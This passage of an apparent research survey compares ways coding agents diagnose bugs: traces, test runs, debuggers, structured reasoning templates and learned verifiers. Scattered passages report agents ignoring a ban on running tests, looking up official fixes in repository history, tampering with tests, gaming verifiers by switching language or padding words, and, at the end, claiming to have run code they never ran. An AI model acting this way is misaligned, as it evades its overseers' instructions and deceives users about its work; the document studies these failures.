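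Wu and colleagues told the models exactly which line was faulty in this comparison, so the traces must have helped with more than finding the fault. *TraceCoder (2026)*, which also uses several agents that work from traces, reports better results than Self-Debugging.

A trace that makes each request ρ times as long saves tokens only if it also cuts the number of requests by more than 1 − 1/ρ. On BigCodeBench, showing one trace made requests 15% longer, so the number of requests had to fall by more than 13%. It fell by 16%, and total token use was 3.9% lower than with ordinary repair. Showing all traces made requests 50% longer and raised total token use by 28%.

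The Breakpoint Debugging study used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and Adnan and Kuhn ran each configuration only once. Their results suggest that stronger models benefit more from traces, but models have improved a great deal since 2024. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every planted fault in short programs without tools, so a trace could add almost nothing there. Any benefit for such models would have to come from longer programs, where a full trace won't fit in the prompt and a person or the model has to choose what to record.

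## Letting coding agents run and debug the program

A coding agent usually works in a cycle of inspecting, editing, running and revising, and it can choose what to observe. It can run a plain test, run a test with added print statements, or use a debugger. These methods differ in what they reveal and in how much work it takes to answer each question.

### Tests, print statements and debuggers

Suppose an agent is repairing `longest_run`. Running the test on [1,1,2,2,2] takes one command and shows that the function returned 2 instead of 3. To learn more, the agent can add `print(i, cur, best)` at the end of the loop and run the test again:

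```
1 2 2
2 0 2
3 1 2
4 2 2
```

The 0 in the second line shows the fault. But the output contains only the values the agent chose to print, and inspecting any others requires another edit and another run. The agent also has to remove the print statement before it submits the patch.

In a debugger, the agent can tell the program to pause before line 8 whenever `cur` is below 1. On this input the program pauses once, with `i` = 2 and `cur` = 0. The agent can then look at any other variable or at the calling function. To test the idea behind a fix without editing the file, it can set `cur` to 1 and let the program continue, and the function then returns 3.

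The drawback of a debugger is that it takes many commands. A print statement in a loop returns all its values at once, while a debugger command returns a small piece of the state, and the model has to process the conversation again before it chooses the next command. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that stepping line by line suits people better than language models.

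All three methods also need a working installation of the project. Lin and colleagues point out that a company using agents has to maintain one for every repository and release.

### What agents lose when they can't run tests

Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 public records of coding agents and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. On average, 57.9% of the runs succeeded, and runs late in an attempt succeeded more often than early ones. These results don't establish that running code helps, because the success rate would also rise if agents improved their patches for other reasons.

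To measure the effect, the team ran a controlled experiment on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. Three agents attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One condition banned running tests and project scripts, two set budgets of one and three test runs, one only reminded the agent that runs use resources, and one had no restriction.

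The table shows the resolve rate (the share of tasks whose final patch passed the benchmark's own tests) under three of the conditions.

| Agent | Tasks | Ban | One run | No restriction | Tokens saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% | 1% |
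| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% | 68% |

For the two commercial agents, the ban lowered the resolve rate by 1.25 percentage points on average. With the ban, Claude Code finished in about half the time. Across all three agents, the outcome was the same with and without the ban in 547 of 600 comparisons. In 29 cases only the unrestricted agent succeeded, and in 24 only the restricted agent did.

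OpenCode did best with a single test run. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could process only 65,000 tokens at once in this setup, and with unlimited runs, test output took up the space needed for everything else. On Lite, OpenCode produced patches for 74 tasks with one run but only 50 with no limit.

The commercial agents had less to gain from testing than one might expect. They made a single edit in 54% to 66% of cases, with or without the ban. On tasks that Claude Code solved in both conditions, only about half of its runs before the first edit returned anything that pointed to the faulty code.

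The agents' own tests were also a poor guide to success. Among the failed cases in which the agent had tested its patch, at least one test run had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. This criterion is easy to meet, since the passing run may have covered unrelated code or come before the last edit. But an agent that misunderstands a bug report is also likely to write tests that match its misunderstanding, and running them can't correct it.

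### Limits of the experiment

With 100 tasks in each comparison, the experiment could miss a modest benefit. Lin and colleagues tested whether the results with and without the ban were equivalent to within five points, and only Codex on Verified passed the test.

The ban was also only an instruction, which the researchers backed up by leaving out the projects' dependencies. Claude Code sometimes ignored it, attempting about 0.8 test runs per task, and a little under half of those gave a usable result. When the researchers blocked test commands outright on Verified, Claude Code resolved 63% of tasks, four percentage points fewer than without restrictions.

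Even then, the agent could read the whole repository, and in the main experiment it also had a plain Python interpreter for simple commands. It could in principle have pasted a self-contained function like `longest_run` into the interpreter and run it. The experiment therefore measures the value of running the project rather than the value of running any code at all.

The models may also have seen the fixes during training, because the benchmark uses public repositories. Claude Code wrote the same patch with and without the ban in 24% of cases and Codex in 1%, so the agents were mostly not reproducing a memorised patch. They could still have memorised roughly where a fix belonged. The team also argues that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B finished training before SWE-bench Verified was released, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because Verified is a subset of the original SWE-bench, published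 in 2023.

### First attempts to add a debugger

Test runs reveal little about a program's intermediate state, so several teams gave agents a debugger. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) built *debug-gym*, an environment in which an agent can use pdb, Python's standard debugger. In one demonstration, a program crashes because a table of Titanic passengers has no column called `Price`. The error message doesn't list the columns that exist. The agent pauses the program at the line that fails, prints the column names, finds `prix` and corrects the code.

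One study compared three agents on SWE-bench Lite. The first could view files, edit them and run the tests. The second also had the Python debugger, pdb, and the third received pdb only after its fifth edit.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger | Debugger after fifth edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
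| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

These gains are large, but the agent without a debugger also had no shell, the command line through which most coding agents run arbitrary commands. To print a value, it had to use one of its ten permitted edits. Because the debugger was the only convenient way for an agent to run its own code, the table can't show that a debugger is better than a shell. On 133 short programming exercises, pdb made no clear difference.

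### A layer between the model and the debugger

*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two agents. One examines the failing program in a debugger and writes a diagnosis, and the other writes the patch. The bugs came from Qwen2.5-Max's failed solutions to BigCodeBench tasks, so each had a clear description, a failing test and a known location.

In one case, a program crashed while converting the contents of a variable to integers. The inspecting agent paused the program, printed the variable and saw `(('1', '2', '3'),)`, a tuple inside another tuple. It flattened the value in the paused program, which then continued without an error. The agent recommended a fix only after this test.

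InspectCoder repaired 67.9% of 607 bugs. The best version of LDB, which records every variable around each block of code, repaired 64.6% with the same model. InspectCoder was also faster, taking 122 seconds per bug compared with 194 for LDB.

The debugger helped only because the team placed a layer of software between it and the model. This layer keeps track of whether the program is running, paused or crashed, rejects commands that make no sense in that state, and shortens the output. When the model controlled pdb directly, the repair rate fell to 25.7%. For example, the model would try to set breakpoints after the program had crashed, which corrupted the session. The paper's text gives the loss as 5.44 points, but the overall pass rates in its results table fit the much larger drop to 25.7%.

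The team also replaced the debugger with a model that simulated its replies. This version repaired 58.9% of the bugs and took more than four times as long as the real debugger. It was less useful than a working debugger session, but far more useful than a real session that the model using it kept breaking.

### Stepping through functions instead of lines

Xiang and colleagues changed what a debugger command returns so that their agent, FramePilot, receives a record of one complete function call, with its arguments, the lines that ran, the values each line changed and the returned value. The agent can jump to the calling function, move forwards and backwards between breakpoints, or ask for a tree of the calls below the current one. For functions with large loops, the record keeps only the first and last iterations, so on a long list it could leave out the iteration where `longest_run` sets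 `cur` to 0.

They compared FramePilot with the same basic agent without a debugger and with ordinary pdb. All three could use a shell. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Agent | Resolved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 55.0% | $1.02 |
| Ordinary pdb | 55.8% | $1.62 |
| FramePilot | 63.8% | $1.28 |

Access to ordinary pdb raised the agent's cost by 60 cents per task and barely increased its resolve rate. The agent tried pdb on 191 tasks, stepped to the next line about ten times in each, and gave up on debugging in 53% of them.

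One of these bugs was in Astropy, an astronomy library, where a function gave wrong results for nested models. The agent with pdb ran 29 commands without clear progress. The cause was a helper function that filled part of a matrix with ones instead of copying in the values it received. A record of that single call to the helper shows the correct input next to the wrong output.

FramePilot's lead over the agent without a debugger was smaller with weaker models, falling from 8.8 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 with Qwen3. The weaker models also used the new commands less often.

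### Making agents use the debugger

Agents often don't use a debugger even when they have one, as happened when they looked for planted faults in short programs. Garg and Huang (2026) tried to change this in *Debug2Fix* with a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and tools. The main agent asks it a question such as "What is the value of X at line Y?", and the subagent runs the debugger and reports back.

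They tested four settings on 186 real Java bugs. In the fourth, the main agent could not edit any file until it had called the subagent.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger tools given directly | Subagent available | Subagent required before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

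The drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with direct tools must have come from bugs on which the agent never used the debugger. Garg and Huang found that it called a debugger tool on only 17 bugs, and it fixed 14 of those, compared with 11 without the tools. Having more tools to choose from may have distracted it, or the drop may be partly chance.

Requiring the agent to use the subagent produced the largest gains, between 10 and 13 points. But this rule also forced the agent to investigate before editing, and no setting forced it to do so with ordinary tools. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the debugger and how much from investigating first.

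GPT-5's total token use per bug nearly tripled, from 347,000 to 995,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about 13%. In a sample of 50 bugs that GPT-5 still failed to fix, the debugger session did not start in 36% of cases, often because the project didn't build. In another 34%, the subagent gave the right answer but the main agent wrote a wrong fix.

On 400 Python tasks, where the subagent was optional, GPT-5 called it on 61% of tasks and gained 5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it on 8% and gained less than 1 point.

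Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) describe two later systems in *Pdb or Not to Be*. In SWE-Doctor, a debugging agent writes a structured diagnosis for a separate agent that writes the patch. They also report that in the SWE-PDB work, untrained models with access to pdb rarely inspected the program's state, and that training significantly improved both their use of the debugger and their results.

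### A shell against a debugger

Most of these experiments added a debugger to an agent but also changed other parts of the system. Magnuson and colleagues compared an agent that had a shell with one that had a debugger in its place. Both agents could see the failing tests and had the same tools for reading and editing files and running tests. The first could run any shell command. The second had pdb and a restricted way of running Python for setup, and it couldn't edit files until a debugger command had succeeded.

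A shell agent and a debugger agent each ran three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The shell agent resolved 56.7% of tasks with either model. The debugger agent resolved 49.6% with Nemotron and 40.3% with GPT-OSS.

A debugger that solves fewer tasks could still be useful if it solved different ones. In a single run of each agent, the debugger agent did solve some tasks that the shell agent missed. InspectCoder had also reported fixing 33 bugs that none of four rival methods fixed. But an agent's results vary between runs, so rerunning the same agent would also solve some tasks that its first run missed.

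To separate the two effects, the researchers used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only failures. Their cross-agent version takes one run from each agent. For two agents that solved the task in *c*₁ and *c*₂ of *n* runs, it is

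cross-agent pass@2 = 1 − (*n* − *c*₁)(*n* − *c*₂) / *n*²

If runs are independent, neither estimate is systematically too high or too low. Here is how they work on three invented tasks, with three runs per agent:

| Task | Shell successes | Debugger successes | Two shell runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 7/9 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

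On task A, the shell agent failed once, so any two of its runs include a success. Choosing one run of each agent at random gives nine possible pairs, and both runs fail in two of them. In one other pair, the debugger agent succeeds and the shell agent fails. Someone who saw only that pair would credit the debugger with a special ability, although the shell agent solves the task more often. On task C, the agents' abilities do complement each other, but a mixed pair is the better choice only if a benchmark contains enough tasks like it.

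SWE-bench Verified did not:

| Model | Two shell runs | Two debugger runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7% | 47.8% | 60.0% |

The mixed pair beat the average of the two same-tool pairs (59.3% for Nemotron and 56.3% for GPT-OSS), but this isn't evidence for the debugger, because a mixed pair can't do worse than that average in expectation. If the two agents solve a task with probabilities *p* and *q*, the mixed pair's expected advantage is (*p* − *q*)²/2. To justify using the debugger for one of two attempts, the mixed pair would have to beat two shell runs.

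Magnuson and colleagues also tested an agent with both the shell and the debugger. It resolved 58.1% of tasks with Nemotron and 57.9% with GPT-OSS, within 1.5 points of the agent that had only the shell. The debugger-only agent's low scores therefore came from losing the shell, and adding the debugger made little difference.

The size of the gap may depend on details of the setup. In a pilot study with one run per agent, the debugger agent resolved 57.0% of tasks with Nemotron, slightly more than the shell agent, and 52.2% with GPT-OSS. The researchers attribute much of what the pilot seemed to show to variation between runs. But the three later debugger runs varied by only about one point around their averages, so chance alone can't explain drops of 7 and 12 points from the pilot. The pilot agent probably differed from the later one in some way.

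The shell had its own disadvantage, since it let the model look up the official fix. In an early run, Nemotron used it to search the repository's history, found the fix and applied it. The researchers then deleted the history and blocked the commands that read it.

### Untrained models and missing hard bugs

One objection to these results is that the models had extensive training on shell commands but never learned to use a debugger. The findings on SWE-PDB support this, as does the way models corrupted their pdb sessions in the InspectCoder experiments. Magnuson and colleagues raise the point themselves, and add that Nemotron's developers list SWE-bench Verified among the sources of its training data, so some of its skill with a shell may be specific to these tasks.

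The reply is a reason to think a debugger might do better in future, but it doesn't show that a debugger would beat a shell. Training also improves how models use the shell, and a shell can already print any value the agent thinks to ask for. Answering the question would require comparing the two tools in a model trained equally on both. The researchers plan to repeat their comparison after training models on pdb.

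Another reply is that the benchmark contains few of the bugs for which people use a debugger. Of the 500 official fixes in SWE-bench Verified, only 22 touch three or more files and 8 change more than 100 lines. The agent with a debugger did worse by about the same margin on small and larger fixes. The gap disappeared on the eight longest fixes, but that is too few to mean much. Lin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from running code on larger fixes either. Of 13 tasks whose fix had at least four separate changes, Claude Code solved six when it was banned from running code and three when it was allowed to.

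However, the size of a fix is a poor measure of how hard the bug is to diagnose. The Astropy bug that an agent could not solve with 29 pdb commands was caused by a single wrong assignment. Grouping tasks by how far the fault lies from the failure, or by how much state an agent must track, would test the reply more directly. Bugs that depend on thread timing would be another test, although Xiang and colleagues expect their interface to be less useful for those.

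Makers of programming tools have started to offer debuggers to agents anyway. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging*, a help page for the development environment IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2, describes how an outside agent such as Claude or Codex can start a debugging session, set breakpoints, step through code and inspect variables and threads. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and the agent collects the evidence. The feature shows that JetBrains expects demand for it, but not that it leads to more fixes. The low usage in the Debug2Fix experiments also suggests that many agents won't use such a debugger unless their instructions or tools push them to.

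## Reasoning through a repository without running it

A coding agent can't run tests or open a debugger until it has a working installation of the project, with the right versions of the language, libraries and system software. Developers often package these as a Docker image, a file that contains everything a program needs to run. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, notes that building an image for an old project can be difficult because packages disappear, interfaces change and system libraries are missing. *Speculative Forking* (2026) points out that each failed attempt also delays testing until slow steps such as package installation finish.

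Agents can do some of this work themselves. In a comparison on 200 repositories in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), Claude Code built 171 images and the best system built 180, averaging 3.3 gigabytes. But many private and older codebases have no reproducible installation or no useful tests, according to *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

Zeng and colleagues also ran four models in a plain Linux system that contained the repository but none of its dependencies. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the models solved 7.1 percentage points fewer tasks on average than with the dependencies installed. GPT-5.4, the strongest, dropped 3 to 4 points, while the commercial agents that Lin and colleagues told not to run tests dropped 1.25. Agents can evidently solve many tasks by reading code, so researchers have tried to help them read it more reliably.

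### Will two patches give the same test results?

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a study from Meta, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether they were equivalent, meaning that every test in the repository's suite would have the same result with both. This is easier than deciding whether two programs behave identically on every possible input, which no algorithm can do in all cases.

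The agent had up to 100 steps to search and read the repository, including the tests. It couldn't run the project's code or look at its history, but it could run small separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves.

One pair of patches came from Django, where the method `y` is supposed to return the last two digits of a year but gave wrong results for years before 1000.

```
# Patch 1
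def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` pads the number to `0476`, whose last two characters are `76`. Patch 2 takes the remainder after division by 100, which is also 76. An agent that reasoned freely stopped there and called the patches equivalent.

But the file that contains `y` also defines its own `format` function, and Python looks for a name in the current file before checking its built-in functions. Django's `format` expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes with an `AttributeError` when the function tries to read the day of the month from the number 476. Running `format(476, "04d")` in a separate Python script would have wrongly suggested that the patch works, because the script would call the built-in `format` instead of Django's.

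The agent found the second definition when Ugare and Chandra made it fill in a template, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. The table shows the template's main parts, with the Django case condensed.

| Part | What the agent must write | Django case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | what counts as equivalent | same result on every test |
| Premises | what each patch changes and what the tests check | both patches change `y`, and a test checks a year before 1000 |
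| Trace for each test with Patch 1 | pass or fail, with the path through the code | `y` calls Django's `format`, which raises an exception: fail |
| Trace for each test with Patch 2 | pass or fail, with the path through the code | the remainder is 76: pass |
| Counterexample | a test with different results, or a reason why none exists | the test for years before 1000 |
| Conclusion | equivalent or not | not equivalent |

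The agent writes the traces itself and no program checks them, so the template can help only by making the agent read and reason more before it decides.

### How often the template helped

Ugare and Chandra first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 difficult pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified, including patches that looked alike but had different test results. Accuracy rose from 78.2% with free reasoning to 88.8% with the template, and the average number of steps rose from 10 to 28.

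The gain came mostly from equivalent pairs. The percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 that differed. With the template, the agent's mistakes fell from 22 to 7 on equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on differing pairs, like the one from Django. The agent still missed 17% of the differences, usually because it didn't follow every relevant path or overlooked something that a test checked.

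Ugare and Chandra's second experiment was closer to practical use. The verifying agent compared 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct, with the official fixes. It could also read the new tests that came with each fix.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the two patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
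| Agent exploring the repository, reasoning freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent exploring the repository, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Measuring only the text similarity of the two patches gave 73%, even with the threshold that worked best on this set. Exploring the repository didn't help Opus until it also had the template. The model may have seen these bugs during training, which could inflate all the scores but should affect the comparison between methods much less.

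Opus still got 14 of the 200 patches wrong. Sometimes it inferred what a function did without tracing it to the end. Sometimes it didn't have the source code of an outside library and inferred a function's behaviour from its name. Running the code once might have exposed this mistake. Opus also found real differences between patches but wrongly predicted that they wouldn't affect the tests.

### Locating faults with a similar template

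Ugare and Chandra adapted the template to fault localisation on the Java bugs in Defects4J. The agent received the failing test but no error message or other information from running it. It had to state what the test expects, trace the calls into the program, name the places where the code would contradict the test, and rank its guesses.

The table uses the stricter score, which counts a bug as found only if the guesses cover every region that the official fix changed. The first row shows results for bugs whose relevant code fits in a single prompt.

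| Bugs | Model | Top-1, free | Top-1, template | Top-5, free | Top-5, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| 90 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 34.4% | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| 90 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 31.1% | 30.0% |

On the larger sample, Opus found four more bugs within five guesses when it used the template, and Sonnet found one fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, and they don't support the paper's statement that the template helps consistently.

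A bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, shows how the template can help. A method called itself until the call stack overflowed. Without the template, the agent placed the bug in that method, where the failure appeared. With it, the agent traced the data back to an earlier line that had overwritten a table entry so that it pointed to itself. The agent did worse when the fault was in a class that the test never called directly, such as one that only stored settings.

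More reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. On 15 questions about code, the template raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but barely changed Sonnet's. On one of these questions, Opus traced five functions and found a case that seemed to need an extra check. Code further along already handled this case, but Opus missed it and gave a confident wrong answer.

### Do agents that reason about behaviour fix more bugs?

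Agents often reason about runtime behaviour without a template. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,955 records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks, drawn from 14 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools. The study used Claude Fable 5 and text patterns to find steps in which the agent worked out values, branches, loops or return values before acting. Three people checked 120 records and agreed with this method on 112.

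About 67% of the records contained such reasoning. Agents resolved 69.8% of tasks in those records and 50.8% in the others.

The 19-point gap could arise even if the reasoning had no effect. A stronger model may both write more about runtime behaviour and fix more bugs. The scaffolds also differ, and one of them, ExpeRepair, asks for an analysis at every stage, so all its records count as containing reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, so some records counted as having no reasoning may come from runs that included it.

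Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, since agents reasoned about behaviour slightly more often on difficult tasks (70.5%) than on easy ones (63.9%). The association also held within each of the four scaffolds with enough records to test, although it was only just statistically significant in three. These tests didn't separate the models within a scaffold.

### Simulating the program at every stage

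To test whether the reasoning itself helps, Liu and colleagues built DeskCheck, a scaffold that requires it. DeskCheck, named after the practice of tracing a program by hand, first reads the repository and then goes through four stages. The last column shows the share of 100 tasks that DeskCheck resolved with MiniMax-M3 as the researchers turned on the reasoning one stage at a time.

| Stage | What the model works out | Resolved |
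|---|---|---|
| No required reasoning | – | 53% |
| Localise | what happens along selected chains of calls, using inputs it makes up | 56% |
| Repair and refine | what the new patch does on chosen inputs, compared with the expected outputs | 58% |
| Audit | whether the patch meets each requirement in the bug report | 61% |
| Validate | unusual inputs and their correct outputs, which it turns into tests and runs | 68% |

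The plain agent, mini-SWE-Agent, also resolved 53%, so dividing the work into stages didn't help by itself. With only 100 tasks, the gains of two or three points could be due to chance. The largest gain, seven points, came from the stage that runs tests. DeskCheck therefore works without running code only until the patch is ready, and much of its advantage seems to come from choosing better tests. For example, one patch had to recognise "DVD" as something other than a book. For non-books, the plain agent tested only "DVD" and "Audiobook", while DeskCheck also tried "dvd" and found that the patch failed.

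Liu and colleagues then ran the full system on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages and often requires changes to several files.

| Model | Basic agent | DeskCheck | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 65.3% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.1% | 59.4% | $0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 51.2% | $0.28 |

Run-to-run variation explains only a small part of the gains. Across the three models, there were 220 cases that only DeskCheck had resolved. The basic agents resolved 37 of these when given two more attempts.

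The team also compared DeskCheck with SWE-Doctor, the system that writes a diagnosis from runtime evidence, on 107 Python tasks. With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck resolved 73.8% of the tasks and SWE-Doctor 60.8%, although SWE-Doctor ran an average of 12.6 tests per task before writing a patch and DeskCheck ran none. DeskCheck's lead may come partly from its later stages, so this comparison doesn't show that simulation locates faults better than running code.

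Simulation has a clearer advantage when a test is hard to set up. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, a function had to raise an error if the main process called it, but not if a forked process (a copy that the main process starts) did. The plain agent wrote a condition that raised the error only if a queue was already set. It spent 14 steps trying to run the function in a forked process, then gave up and submitted the untested patch, which passed two of the five tests.

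DeskCheck began with the same wrong condition. It then simulated a call from the main process, found that no error would occur, and changed the condition to check whether the current process has a parent. The new patch passed all five tests.

### Predicting test results to train agents

Developers of coding agents need to judge many patches to pick the best of several attempts, choose good examples for fine-tuning, and give rewards in reinforcement learning. They normally do this by running tests, but each training task then needs its own installation. Verifiers that don't run code avoid this setup, but they can react to superficial features such as coding style, according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026).

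In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the full record of an agent's attempt and predict whether the patch passes the tests. Each attempt's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's result on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

In reinforcement learning, adding the score to the reward from real tests gave 54.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The tests only give a pass or a fail, while the score can also distinguish between two failed attempts. On four other benchmarks, training with the score alone worked about as well as training with tests alone.

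Dockerless, the verifier built by Zeng and colleagues, reads the bug report, the official fix and the new patch, then writes two to four questions, such as whether the patch could break other parts of the project. Separate agents search the repository for answers with read-only tools, and the verifier then scores the patch. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, it ranked a randomly chosen correct patch above an incorrect one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 without special training. Without the questions it still reached 78.3%, so most of its ability came from comparing the patches.

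Zeng and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter agent with three kinds of reward:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| An earlier verifier that doesn't search the repository | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |

Dockerless came within 1.3 points of real tests on every benchmark. But real tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so a worse reward had little room to fall behind.

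### How many errors each use can bear

An agent can make many mistakes in its reasoning and still produce a correct patch, because later evidence may correct them or the patch may not depend on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, used a model to check the claims in 400 agent records, and it judged 13.5% of those about existing code to be wrong. Of the successful attempts, 96.7% contained at least one wrong claim. However, the researchers traced 127 of 188 failed patches back to a few such claims.

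Choosing among several attempts requires only that a correct one gets the highest score. Choosing training examples also tolerates some scoring errors, because the developer can discard many good examples. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on the 4,000 attempts that Dockerless scored highest out of 16,000, and this worked about as well as fine-tuning on 4,000 attempts collected with full installations.

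A reward has to score ordinary attempts accurately as well as the best ones. Shum and colleagues found two verifiers that were almost equally good at choosing the best attempt, but training collapsed when one of them was used as the reward. That verifier was worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, and its scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match the real chance of success.

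The effect of random errors on a pass/fail reward is easy to calculate. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong patches that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct patches that it rejects. A correct patch then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that such errors shrink the training signal by a factor of *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the two error rates. In the test with 100 correct and 100 wrong patches, 93% accuracy means that the error rates add up to 0.14, so *J* is 0.86. For the text comparison with 73% accuracy, *J* is 0.46.

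Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error in its rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added noise to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve short Python problems. Noise of up to 20% lowered performance by about one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about two. They warn that the true losses could be larger and that these figures don't set a general limit.

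A verifier's mistakes are rarely random, and a model can learn to exploit them. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repeated words that fooled the language detector. If a verifier guesses what a library does from its function names, training could teach an agent to call functions with convincing names.

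Real tests have the same weakness. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that some agents passed tests by looking up the official solution or tampering with the tests. Monitoring the agents' behaviour and filtering out poor tasks cut the share of tasks resolved this way from 28.6% to 0.6%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays reliable as the model improves.

Tests also reject some correct patches. Liu and colleagues had three people read the patches for 234 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both DeskCheck and the plain agent had failed with MiniMax-M3. The readers judged 94 of DeskCheck's patches and 96 of the plain agent's to be correct. In one case, the tests called five helper functions by names that weren't in the bug report. A verifier that learns from test results can learn to reject correct patches too.

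Accepting a patch without running it leaves the least room for error, because a single wrong decision can put a bug into the software. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patches are correct and a verifier makes mistakes at the same rate as Opus did on the 170 difficult pairs when using the template. It would accept 558 correct patches and 69 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted patches would be wrong, compared with 40% without a check. Ordinary patches are probably easier to judge. But Opus could compare each patch with a second one, which a developer fixing a new bug usually doesn't have.

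*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check patches that needs neither tests nor an official fix. A model reads the patch without seeing the bug report and describes the problem the patch seems to solve. If this description doesn't match the report, the agent gets advice and revises the patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the check raised GPT-5-mini's resolve rate from 56.2% to 63.2% and MiniMax-2.5's from 75.8% to 79.4%. A false alarm usually leads only to another revision, but about a fifth of MiniMax-2.5's final patches were still wrong.

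## How far an assistant's claims about code behaviour can be trusted

A coding assistant that has read `longest_run` might tell its user, "For [1,1,2,2,2], this returns 3." That answer is wrong, so the assistant must have predicted it from the source code. But a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell, because the assistant could report an observed result in the same words. Similarly, "The tests pass" may mean that the assistant ran the tests and saw them pass, or only that it expects them to pass.

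The difference matters because predictions are often wrong, especially for complex code.

### Reports of work that never happened

Models sometimes present a prediction as an observation. Halstead and Westover describe a request for OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out some code exactly as written and state the result. They report that models given tasks beyond their abilities sometimes claim to have completed them, and that these models' written reasoning often shows that the claim is deliberate.

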